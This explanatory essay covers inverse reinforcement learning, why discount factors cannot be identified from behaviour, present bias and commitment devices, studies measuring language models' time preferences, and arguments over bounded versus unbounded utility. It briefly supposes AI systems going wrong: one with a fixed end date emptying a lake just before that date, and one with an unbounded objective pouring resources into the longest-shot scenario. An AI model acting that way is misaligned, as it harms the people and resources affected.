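Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace inverse reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Rawat and Rust believe the method's largest published application is a study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes based on those estimates were 16% to 24% better than before.

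The method has four steps:

1. Record the situations people were in and what they chose.
2. Propose a reward function, a discount factor and a rule for how people turn rewards into choices.
3. Calculate how someone like that would behave.
4. Compare the result with the record, adjust the reward function and repeat until the two match.

The rule in the second step usually allows for some noise. The probability of choosing action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where Q is the discounted reward a person can expect after that action and σ measures how erratic their choices are. Calculating Q requires a value for the discount factor γ, which most methods assume. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of such models, treats γ as a known input.

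### Cake or fruit

Suppose someone chooses between cake and fruit at lunch every day. Cake is more enjoyable, while fruit leads to better health ten years later. The table gives two explanations of this person's choices.

| | Impatient, and values health | Patient, and indifferent to health |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pleasure from cake today | 3 | 0.85 |
| Value of better health in ten years | 20 | 0 |
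| Yearly discount factor | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Value of that health as seen today | 2.15 | 0 |
| Advantage of cake | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With σ at 1, both explanations predict that this person picks cake about 70% of the time, so watching more lunches won't show which one is right. But an AI that orders lunch for this person and counts all years equally should order fruit if the first explanation is right and cake if the second is.

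### Every discount factor fits

Pitis's result that the same optimal policy fits any γ has a counterpart for people who choose imperfectly. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) studied the models economists use for choices such as when to retire, and proved that choices alone can't identify the discount factor. An economist can assume any discount factor. Once they also assume a distribution for the random influences on people's choices and the utilities of one reference option, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data.

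Charles Manski is credited with an earlier proof that a model in which people have no concern for the future fits their behaviour as well as any other model. For example, a woman who pays into a pension may be planning for old age, or she may just enjoy making the payments.

A formula in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why. For a task with a fixed end, take the probability π(a | s) with which someone chooses each action, and any numbers v for the states at each step, with v equal to zero at the end. Then the reward

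r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

reproduces the behavior exactly. Here v(s′) is the number for the next state. Since the formula works for any γ, a different γ only changes the reward that goes with it.

We can tell the explanations apart by changing the future outcome while keeping the present one fixed. If the pension fund announces that it will pay nothing, the planner stops contributing, while the enthusiast continues. If the health benefit in the lunch example arrives after five years instead of ten, the impatient person values it at 6.55 and picks cake only 3% of the time, while the indifferent person still picks cake 70% of the time.

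Economists look for natural changes of this kind, such as a change in the price at which students expect to resell their textbooks. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) proves that such evidence doesn't always identify a single discount factor. It narrows the possibilities to a finite list of values, provided that values close to 1 are ruled out in advance. Unfortunately, those are the values that give people in the distant future the most weight.

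Abbring and Daljord note that researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95. This convention may do little harm in a study of textbook sales, but nobody chose it with lives in the distant future in mind. An AI that kept 0.95 as its yearly discount factor would give a life in 100 years about 0.006 times the weight of a life today.

### Small errors can have large effects

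Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor, γ, does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward function. Any error in γ, however small, can put the inferred function about 0.5 from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how differently two reward functions rank policies. Two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated.

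For example, suppose an AI assumes that someone's discount factor is 0.99. It can't rule out that this person gets a bonus of 990 for entering a certain café and a penalty of 1,000 one step later, because at that discount factor the two cancel exactly and don't affect behavior. If the AI later learns that the correct factor is 0.98 and plans with that, the penalty counts for only 980. Each visit then seems to be worth an extra 10, and the AI may send the person to the café again and again.

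This is a worst case, and an algorithm biased towards simple reward functions would probably never infer such a strange bonus. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions in advance, but the restricted set must still include the true one. They also point out that published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so errors in γ are likely.

### A gym membership

People who discount hyperbolically create a further problem, which the same two researchers study in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024). In their example, the rewards are −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefit one step after that. The person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining,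 exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

A naive person (the re-planner described earlier) joins and then goes home, a sophisticated person (the predictor) never joins, and a resolute person exercises as planned.

Suppose an AI sees someone walk past the gym. This could be a sophisticated person who values the benefit at 30 and would be grateful for help, or someone who values it at 10, for whom exercise isn't worth the effort even without discounting.

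Skalse and Abate prove a much more general result. Even if the AI knows the person's discount function and the exact probability of each of their actions, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behavior but has a different best plan under some other way of discounting. This holds in nearly all environments that are certain to end, as long as the two ways of discounting treat the next step differently. So to correct a hyperbolic discounter's bias, an AI would need to know what the person would do without that bias, which it can't work out from behavior alone.

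### Separating values from mistakes

An AI could also try to infer people's biases and values together instead of assuming the biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't separate the two. Any set of values fits any behavior if it comes with a suitable account of how the person turns values into actions. Someone who smokes every day might

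- want to do exactly what they do, and do it perfectly,
- want the exact opposite, and get every decision wrong,
- want nothing, and act from habit, or
- value their health, and give in to temptation.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. The first three explanations are about as simple as possible because they need little beyond a description of the behavior, while the fourth also has to specify which temptations affect the smoker and how strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that realistic explanations are more complex is partly informal, but it is hard to see how a full account of human weakness could be short.

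They conclude that an AI needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be. They don't think the problem is hopeless, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. People must therefore share some of these assumptions, and designers could try to build them into the AI.

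### A model that allows for temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a model that infers a character's preferences from the route they take through a small town to find lunch. In the model, each restaurant offers some pleasure on arrival and some benefit afterwards. The character may discount hyperbolically, either naively or with foresight, and may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. The model compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases by calculating how probable each one is, given the route.

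One character heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. In the model, either naive discounting or a very erratic choice can explain this. Another character takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, which makes sense for someone who expects to be tempted.

In one test, a character ate donuts on two trips and took a longer route to the café on a third. A standard model infers that this character prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the character prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the character preferred the café, but the margin of error includes an even split.

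In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the character liked the café. They rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the most plausible explanation of the later trips. People who hadn't seen this evidence more often suggested that the character had a false belief or simply preferred the destination.

These results suggest that the model's inferences about temptation somewhat resemble people's, but they can't show that it finds anyone's true preferences, because the characters are fictional. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard than human guesses. The model also treats a person's utilities before discounting as their preferences, which assumes that impatience isn't one of the things people value.

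### When an AI nudges people

An AI that encourages people to do their physical therapy needs to predict when they will give up, but it doesn't need a complete theory of what they value. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such an AI should model people as hyperbolic discounters.

Simulated people could either work toward a distant goal worth 1 or settle for a nearer distraction worth between 0.1 and 0.5. At each step the AI could send a reminder that made the person temporarily more patient. The AI gained 1 if the person reached the goal, lost 1 if they chose the distraction and lost 0.1 for every reminder.

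All the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. One AI modeled this approximately, while another treated them as exponential discounters with γ equal to 1/(1 + k), where k sets how fast the hyperbolic weights fall. Both models give the same weight to a reward one step away, but with k at 1, a reward five steps away has a weight of 0.17 in the hyperbolic model and 0.03 in the exponential one. The second AI therefore overestimated people's impatience and tended to send too many reminders.

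When the AI knew how people's actions would change their situation, the hyperbolic model did as well as an ideal AI that knew everything. When the AI had to learn this from experience, the exponential model did better on average across 1,000 random environments. The hyperbolic model was still more accurate about how people valued their options, but its errors more often led the AI to withhold a reminder that someone needed. The hyperbolic model also took far more computing time.

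So hyperbolic discounting mattered in these tests only when the AI understood the rest of the situation well. The environments were small, with 8 to 20 states, and the simulated people never reversed their plans, although such reversals are what make hyperbolic discounting most troublesome in real life. Moore and colleagues also assumed that the distant goal was the right one and that a missed reminder was worse than an unnecessary one. If someone would really rather watch television than do the exercises, they would still score every successful nudge as a benefit to that person.

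### The plan or the moment

Even an AI that knows exactly how the gym member discounts and what the benefit is worth to them still has to decide whether to help them exercise or go home.

The case for exercise is that the person wants to go home only briefly. One step before the session, exercising is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 more than going home, and it is also ahead at every earlier date. Many people also regret giving in. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wanting to quit. An AI that learned from this behavior alone would keep buying the cigarettes. A system that chooses what people see online has the same problem if it learns only from their clicks, because it will offer them more of whatever tempts them.

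One objection to correcting for present bias is that the original plan may have been the mistake. People can easily underestimate how unpleasant exercise will be when it is still a week away, and someone who joins a gym and stops going may just have found out that they hate it. If so, an AI that treats their quitting as present bias misreads a real preference. Some people also care more about enjoying today than about an extra healthy year at 85, and it isn't obvious that an AI should overrule them. Making the decision for them is paternalistic even if the AI is right about their interests.

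It is also unclear which plan the AI should enforce, because a hyperbolic discounter's preference depends on when someone asks. The table shows whether the person wants, at each of three times, to join and exercise, depending on how much they value the benefit.

| Value of the benefit | Ten steps before joining | When deciding whether to join | After joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | No | No |
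| 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An AI that ignored discounting would recommend exercise whenever the benefit is worth more than 17. If the benefit is worth 20, the AI would push someone to join a gym they don't want to join, based on an opinion they held ten steps earlier. That seems much harder to defend than helping the person in the third row, who joined voluntarily and wavered only when the session began.

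### Commitments that people choose

An AI can avoid much of this problem by letting people commit in advance. Suppose it offers a contract under which anyone who joins the gym and then goes home loses 2. Someone who values the benefit at 30 would then rather exercise than go home (−1 against −2). If they are sophisticated and walked past the gym before, they will sign, exercise and never incur the penalty. Someone who values the benefit at 10 would rather take the penalty than exercise, so they won't sign. The AI can therefore distinguish two people whose earlier behavior was identical without guessing which of them is biased.

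Naive people are harder to help because, like the re-planner, they see no reason to pay for a commitment, although they might accept a free one. An AI could show them a record of their broken plans and let them decide whether to commit.

A commitment can also go wrong, for example if the person gets injured. One remedy is to let people cancel a session without penalty if they do so a day ahead (taking each time step to be a day). Someone who is only tempted to skip a session won't cancel, because a day ahead they still want to exercise, but someone who has learned that they hate the gym will. The rule stops people from acting on impulse but lets them change their minds, so it seems a better default than enforcing the original plan or obeying every momentary choice.

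### People who leave no behavior to learn from

Correcting present bias makes people's choices about their own lives more consistent, but it doesn't determine how much future generations should count. Suppose someone discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with β = 0.5 and a yearly γ of 0.97. Removing the present bias raises β to 1, which doubles the weight of everything after the present, so an outcome 200 years away has a weight of about 0.002 instead of 0.001.

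Even that small number has no good basis, because it applies the rate at which someone discounts their own future to other people's lives. A woman who saves carefully for her old age may not care at all what happens in 2300, while a smoker who can't quit may give a tenth of his income to protect forests for people he will never meet. Estimates of patience also come mostly from choices whose results people live to see, so they are little help in setting weights for a thousand years from now.

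An AI could also learn from donations, wills and votes how much living people care about later generations. But it can't observe the behavior of people who will be born in 2200, so the designer has to supply any weight on their interests beyond what living people already give them.

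## Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers have measured how language models weigh the future by asking them the questions economists ask people, such as whether they would prefer a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later. The delays are usually between a few days and ten years, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would treat people who live centuries from now.

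### A thousand dollars now or more later

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum at which a model would be equally likely to choose either option. If that sum is $2,000 after 24 months, for example, money 24 months away has a weight of 0.5.

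A hyperbolic curve fit GPT-4o's discount weights closely, while an exponential one fit poorly. The hyperbolic fit also improved as models got larger. The main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models place "considerable weight on future value", because hyperbolic weights fall more slowly in the long run than exponential ones. But hyperbolic discounting can still be steep enough to give the future little weight. If it halves the value of money after one month, money five years away gets a weight of only 0.016, compared with about 0.78 under exponential discounting at 5% a year.

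Five years of data are also far too little to determine how much weight a model gives later centuries. Suppose one model has hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + 0.02t), with t in months, and another has exponential weights that match them at the start and after 60 months. The two sets of weights never differ by more than 0.06 between those points. After 200 years, the hyperbolic weight is 0.02 and the exponential weight is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, about a trillion times smaller.

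### The interest rates behind the choices

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum later. They asked each question 20 times, reversed the order of the options in half the repetitions, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's answers. Overall rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows four models' rates for each delay.

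| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

A hyperbolic discounter's rate falls as the delay gets longer. The rates for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus hardly change with delay, so these models look much more like exponential discounters. This is evidence against a general trend toward hyperbolic discounting in more capable models, although Gemini 3 Pro's rate does fall. GPT-4o's rate falls mainly after the first month, which may reflect a fixed inconvenience of waiting for any payment rather than hyperbolic discounting. An inconvenience worth about 55 cents would by itself raise the one-month rate from 6% to almost 13%. Fish and colleagues suggest a similar reason for high one-month rates.

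All these rates are low by human standards. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33% a year on average, though estimates varied widely. But a finance textbook might recommend a rate of roughly 5%. Someone who cares equally about every year of their life, and can earn 5% on savings, should still prefer $100 now to $103 next year. The models' answers may therefore involve no pure time preference.

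A user's instructions can easily override these default rates. When Fish and colleagues told 15 models which interest rate the user wanted, every model chose the matching option at least 94% of the time.

### Telling a model to think about the future

Vaguer instructions worked much less well in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, September 2025). The study gave 12 models a list of eight questions, each offering a choice between an earlier and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents after four weeks. The earlier one came after one week and fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model had to name the first question in which it would rather wait.

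The researchers repeated the test after telling the models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", and converted the answers into discount factors. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the largest possible difference between the two conditions, which was 0.33. GPT-4o discounted more heavily when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented, and Grok-3 gave the same answer every time.

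The list is too coarse to measure patience, however. Waiting three weeks for 20 cents instead of 19 is worthwhile at any discount rate below about 143% a year, so people who discount at 5% and at 33% would both switch at the second question. The test can show whether a model becomes impatient when told to, but not whether an already patient model becomes more patient.

When the researchers asked one model how it had reached its answer, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making". Models' explanations of their own answers aren't very reliable, but a model might indeed choose what it predicts a typical person would choose, and then act quite differently when it has a task of its own.

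### When two measurements disagree

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use to estimate k, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one later.

| Who answered | k per day | Weight of money one year away |
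|---|---|---|
| Human control group | 0.013 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 0.63 |

By this measure, the models discount five to eight times less steeply than people. (Rios-Sialer and colleagues give the range as three to eight times, but the lower figure matches a test in which they told Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin patient.)

The researchers also tested the two Qwen models with a second method, raising or lowering the later sum until the model changed its answer. The average k was 0.076 for Qwen3-4B and 0.084 for Qwen3-8B, meaning that both discounted about six times as steeply as people do. The Qwen3-8B average is based on only 8 of the 27 questions, because the researchers found no sum at which the model switched on the others. When asked to explain its reasoning before answering, Qwen3-4B turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. In another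 test, it argued for taking $14 immediately and then answered that it would wait.

These small models don't seem to have a stable discount rate that a better questionnaire could find. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similar problem. Waiting should become more attractive as the extra payment grows and less attractive as the delay grows, but most of the models it tested didn't follow this pattern.

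### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, that affect such choices. One of their methods was activation patching, in which researchers copy some of a model's internal activity from one prompt into its processing of another and see whether the answer changes. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, a broad range that covers 19 of the model's 36 layers, and three of them singled out a component in layer 24. The layers in this range also carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far.

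In these layers, the model's activity orders time horizons from seconds to centuries. The researchers then steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activity as it ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to turn a 50% chance into 77%. Stronger steering made the model's writing worse.

So the internal activity influences the choice, at least in this one small model. But a model needs some representation of centuries just to rank them as longer than decades, and having one doesn't mean it gives any weight to the people who will live in them.

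### Payments that arrive too late

In a larger test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 investment prompts each. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also included a time horizon. When the horizon was one, two or five years, only the six-month payment would arrive in time, so the researchers counted that choice as coherent.

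Only frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were coherent 95% to 100% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 50%, because it almost always chose whichever option came first in the prompt.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeed by following a crude rule of taking the earlier payment whenever the horizon is under ten years. But the later payment always arrives in year ten, so careful reasoning would lead to the same choices. Moving that payment to year three in some prompts would help distinguish the two explanations. Better evidence of shallow reasoning comes from horizons of 20 and 50 years, where the smaller Claude models' choices depended on the order of the options.

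A high score on this test shows that a model can work out which outcomes fall within a deadline and ignore the rest, not that it is patient. An agent with a fixed end date uses the same skill when it empties a lake just before that date.

When the prompt gave no horizon, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. Even the smallest later payment amounts to a return of about 18% a year, so these choices are compatible with a discount rate of zero or of 15%.

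### From answers to actions

A model's choices on a questionnaire may not match what it does as an agent. *Why wait?* (2026) notes that discount rates measured in laboratories only weakly predict behavior elsewhere. Abels and colleagues found a similar gap between language models' survey answers and their play in games.

Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence of consistency. They used a series of two-way choices to estimate how much models valued various outcomes, then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated value just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many options, but the models were only answering questions. Running a pension fund for a year would be a much better test, because the model would have to keep choosing to wait while facing other demands on the money.

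### Questions about future generations

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to testing how models value future people, though it mainly studies whether models pick up traits from characters in stories. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which a character argues either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today. In some versions, the characters on one side were associated with elite universities such as Yale, and those on the other side with less prestigious ones. The researchers then asked the model 16 open questions about moral priorities and had it choose between fictional charities.

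| Version of GPT-4.1 | Future-focused answers | Chose the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the stories | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favor future generations | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favor people alive today | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Before this training, GPT-4.1 strongly favored the charities that help people today. Yet it was one of the most patient models in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, with an implied interest rate of only 4.1%. A model's patience about money therefore doesn't reliably predict how it ranks future generations against people alive now.

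The preference was also easy to change. Training on stories that argued for both sides, with universities assigned at random, raised the share of future-focused charity choices from 16% to 69% but barely affected the answers to open questions. If two measures of the same attitude can differ this much, neither reliably measures how much weight the model gives to future people. A model might also choose the present-focused charity because it seems more likely to succeed, without thinking that later people matter less.

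Related studies don't fill this gap. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) had models score the long-term effects of policies in five-year steps, but only up to 30 years. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a model could give the same forecast whether it gave weight only to people alive today or to everyone who might ever live.

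None of these experiments measures how a model's concern for people changes with the century they live in, and none involves comparing futures with different population sizes. The newest models in the discounting studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and their developers have since released newer ones.

The nearest thing to a test of population size is another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, who asked models to choose between different numbers of lives in different countries. They found that a logarithmic curve often fit the choices very well:

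U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants. On this curve, going from 1,000 lives to 10,000 adds as much value as going from a million to ten million. If a model applied the curve to gambles, it would prefer saving a million lives for certain to an even chance of saving either one life or 999 billion. It would choose the gamble only if the larger number were above a trillion. The logarithm has no upper limit, so a large enough number of lives can still outweigh almost any risk of failure.

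## Why utility functions are bounded

If an agent maximizes expected utility and its utility has no upper limit, it will give up almost anything for a tiny chance at a large enough prize. The logarithmic curve that often fits language models' choices about lives has no upper limit. A bounded utility function prevents such trades. Unbounded utility also conflicts with some very plausible principles of rational choice, but bounded utility has serious problems of its own.

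### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon. His victim, Pascal, maximizes expected happy days, with no upper limit and no discounting, and values the contents of his wallet at one happy day. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal thinks the chance that he will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), so the expected gain is

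10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Larger promises are less believable, but their probability may fall too slowly to offset their size. Pascal himself thinks the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, a larger promise wouldn't help the mugger. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in 2007, explained in *Pascal's Mugging* why it may not. Solomonoff induction, a standard way to assign probabilities, assigns higher probability to hypotheses that a short computer program can describe, and some short programs describe enormous numbers. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 that is 7.6 trillion levels high. If each extra arrow made the promise a thousand times less likely to be true, the promise would still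 grow much faster than its probability fell.

| Happy days promised | Probability | Expected happy days |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 = 27 | 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 3↑↑3 = 7.6 trillion | 10⁻²³ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 10⁻²⁶ | Too many to write out |

In the last row, dividing by 10²⁶ makes practically no difference to the size of the number.

Another reply is that some other stranger might reward Pascal just as generously for refusing. But the two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities match almost exactly, because with payoffs this large even a tiny difference in probability would decide what Pascal does.

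In Yudkowsky's version, which LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* quotes, the mugger threatens to simulate and kill a vast number of people unless he gets five dollars. An upper limit on utility doesn't help against a threat, so the utility function needs a lower limit too.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger doesn't need to appeal to magic, because he can cite estimates that about ten quadrillion people could live in the future. If that is right, even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction is worth ten lives in expectation. An AI system with an unbounded objective could think of such scenarios without any mugger and spend its resources on whichever had the highest expected value.

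### A gamble that is better than all its prizes

The St Petersburg gamble, which dates from the eighteenth century, shows that unbounded utility causes trouble even without strange hypotheses. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If that takes n tosses, the player gets 2ⁿ units of utility. The expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize it can pay, so the player is certain to be disappointed. If the payoffs pass through the bounded curve from the Near and Far example, x/(x + 10), the gamble is worth only as much as a certain payoff of about 4.3.

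In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) shows that gambles of this kind lead to a contradiction. Suppose two of them depend on the same series of tosses. Gamble A is the usual one, and Gamble B is the same except that it starts counting at the second toss. Both offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they seem equally good.

Now suppose the player learns how many tosses it took to get tails, counting from the second toss, but not how the first toss landed. If that number is n, B pays 2ⁿ. A pays 2 if the first toss was tails and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it was heads.

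| n | B pays | A pays | Average for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 or 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 or 16 | 9 |
| Any n | 2ⁿ | 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2ⁿ + 1 |

A is better by one unit whatever the player learns. It seems to follow that A is better before the player learns anything, but we have just concluded that the gambles are equally good.

A bound removes the contradiction because A is no longer better in every case. If no prize can exceed 1,024, then when n = 10, B yields 1,024 for certain, while A yields either 2 or 1,024 and averages 513.

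In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published similar impossibility results. They show that unbounded preferences conflict with the principle that improving every gamble in an infinite mixture improves the mixture.

Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2021 that agents with unbounded utility can also make foreseeably bad choices. Suppose an agent holds a St Petersburg ticket and someone offers to tell it what the ticket will pay. Any answer will be finite, so the agent will then pay a fee of 1 to swap its ticket for a fresh one. But a fresh ticket minus the fee is worse than the ticket it started with. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 1 not to hear the answer.

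### Bets that win one by one and lose together

The philosopher Vann McGee published another argument in 1999, now known as McGee's Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. In a simple version of the argument, someone again tosses a coin until it lands tails. The table shows what the first four bets in an endless series pay.

| Toss that lands tails | Probability | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
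|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | +9 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −22 | −1 |

Bet 1 has an expected value of 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, and each later bet has half the expected value of the one before. An agent that judges the bets one at a time accepts all of them and loses 1 whenever the coin lands tails. The stakes roughly double with each bet, so if utility is bounded, eventually no possible prize makes the next bet worth taking.

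McGee acknowledged that nobody can make infinitely many bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes his reply that it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices to make.

A reader of that essay raises a better objection in a comment. The sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − … goes to plus or minus infinity depending on how we group its terms, but nobody concludes that there must be a largest number. Similarly, the table gives an expected gain when added up by columns and a certain loss when added up by rows, which perhaps shows only that some infinite sums have no meaningful total. But an agent still has to decide which bets to accept, and judging each one by its expected value leads to a loss.

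### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Bounded utility looks much less attractive in a different sequence of choices. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999 and otherwise nothing. He then keeps offering tickets, each with ten times as many years as the last and a probability 0.1% lower.

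| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks like an excellent deal. But if every ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, and the person should accept almost certain death that night. The same reasoning works for any good that can come in ever larger amounts, such as lives saved. Every theory of how to value gambles must therefore have at least one of three properties:

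- Recklessness: however good a certain outcome is, an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently large prize is better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

An agent that maximizes an unbounded expected utility is reckless, while one whose utility has an upper bound is timid. Suppose a devil repeatedly offers an agent more years in exchange for a slightly lower chance of getting them. If the agent's utility is x/(x + 10), where x is the number of years, it accepts four trades and stops with a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years, for an expected utility of 0.995011. It refuses a fifth trade because, however many years the devil offers, the expected utility cannot exceed 0.995010.

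It may seem reasonable to refuse a gamble that means almost certainly losing a long and happy life for a small chance at a prize. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that utility must be bounded, because otherwise some prize would be large enough to justify that gamble.

But timidity has stranger consequences when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life is extremely close to the upper limit of utility. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A bounded agent can prefer the first gamble, because avoiding the extra second of misery matters more to it than gaining almost 10⁸⁰ happy years. Goodsell adapts a similar case from McGee,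 in which a chance of a chocolate bar outweighs an equal chance of saving an enormous number of lives if enough other people are already safe.

Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound even harder to accept, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. An agent whose utility was near the lower bound would take extreme risks with other people's suffering, because making things worse would hardly reduce its utility.

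Even an agent with bounded utility can favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that people in the past also had excellent lives. If the historians are right, the world is so close to the upper limit of utility that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. The agent might therefore pass up helping everyone alive and choose a policy that helps a few people, and only if the historians are wrong.

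In that example the right policy depends on events that nobody can now affect. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that reckless theories can't fully avoid this problem either, so it is a less decisive objection to bounded utility than it seems. Suppose lottery W creates 2ⁿ happy lives with probability 1/2ⁿ. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer, so W is better than each of them.

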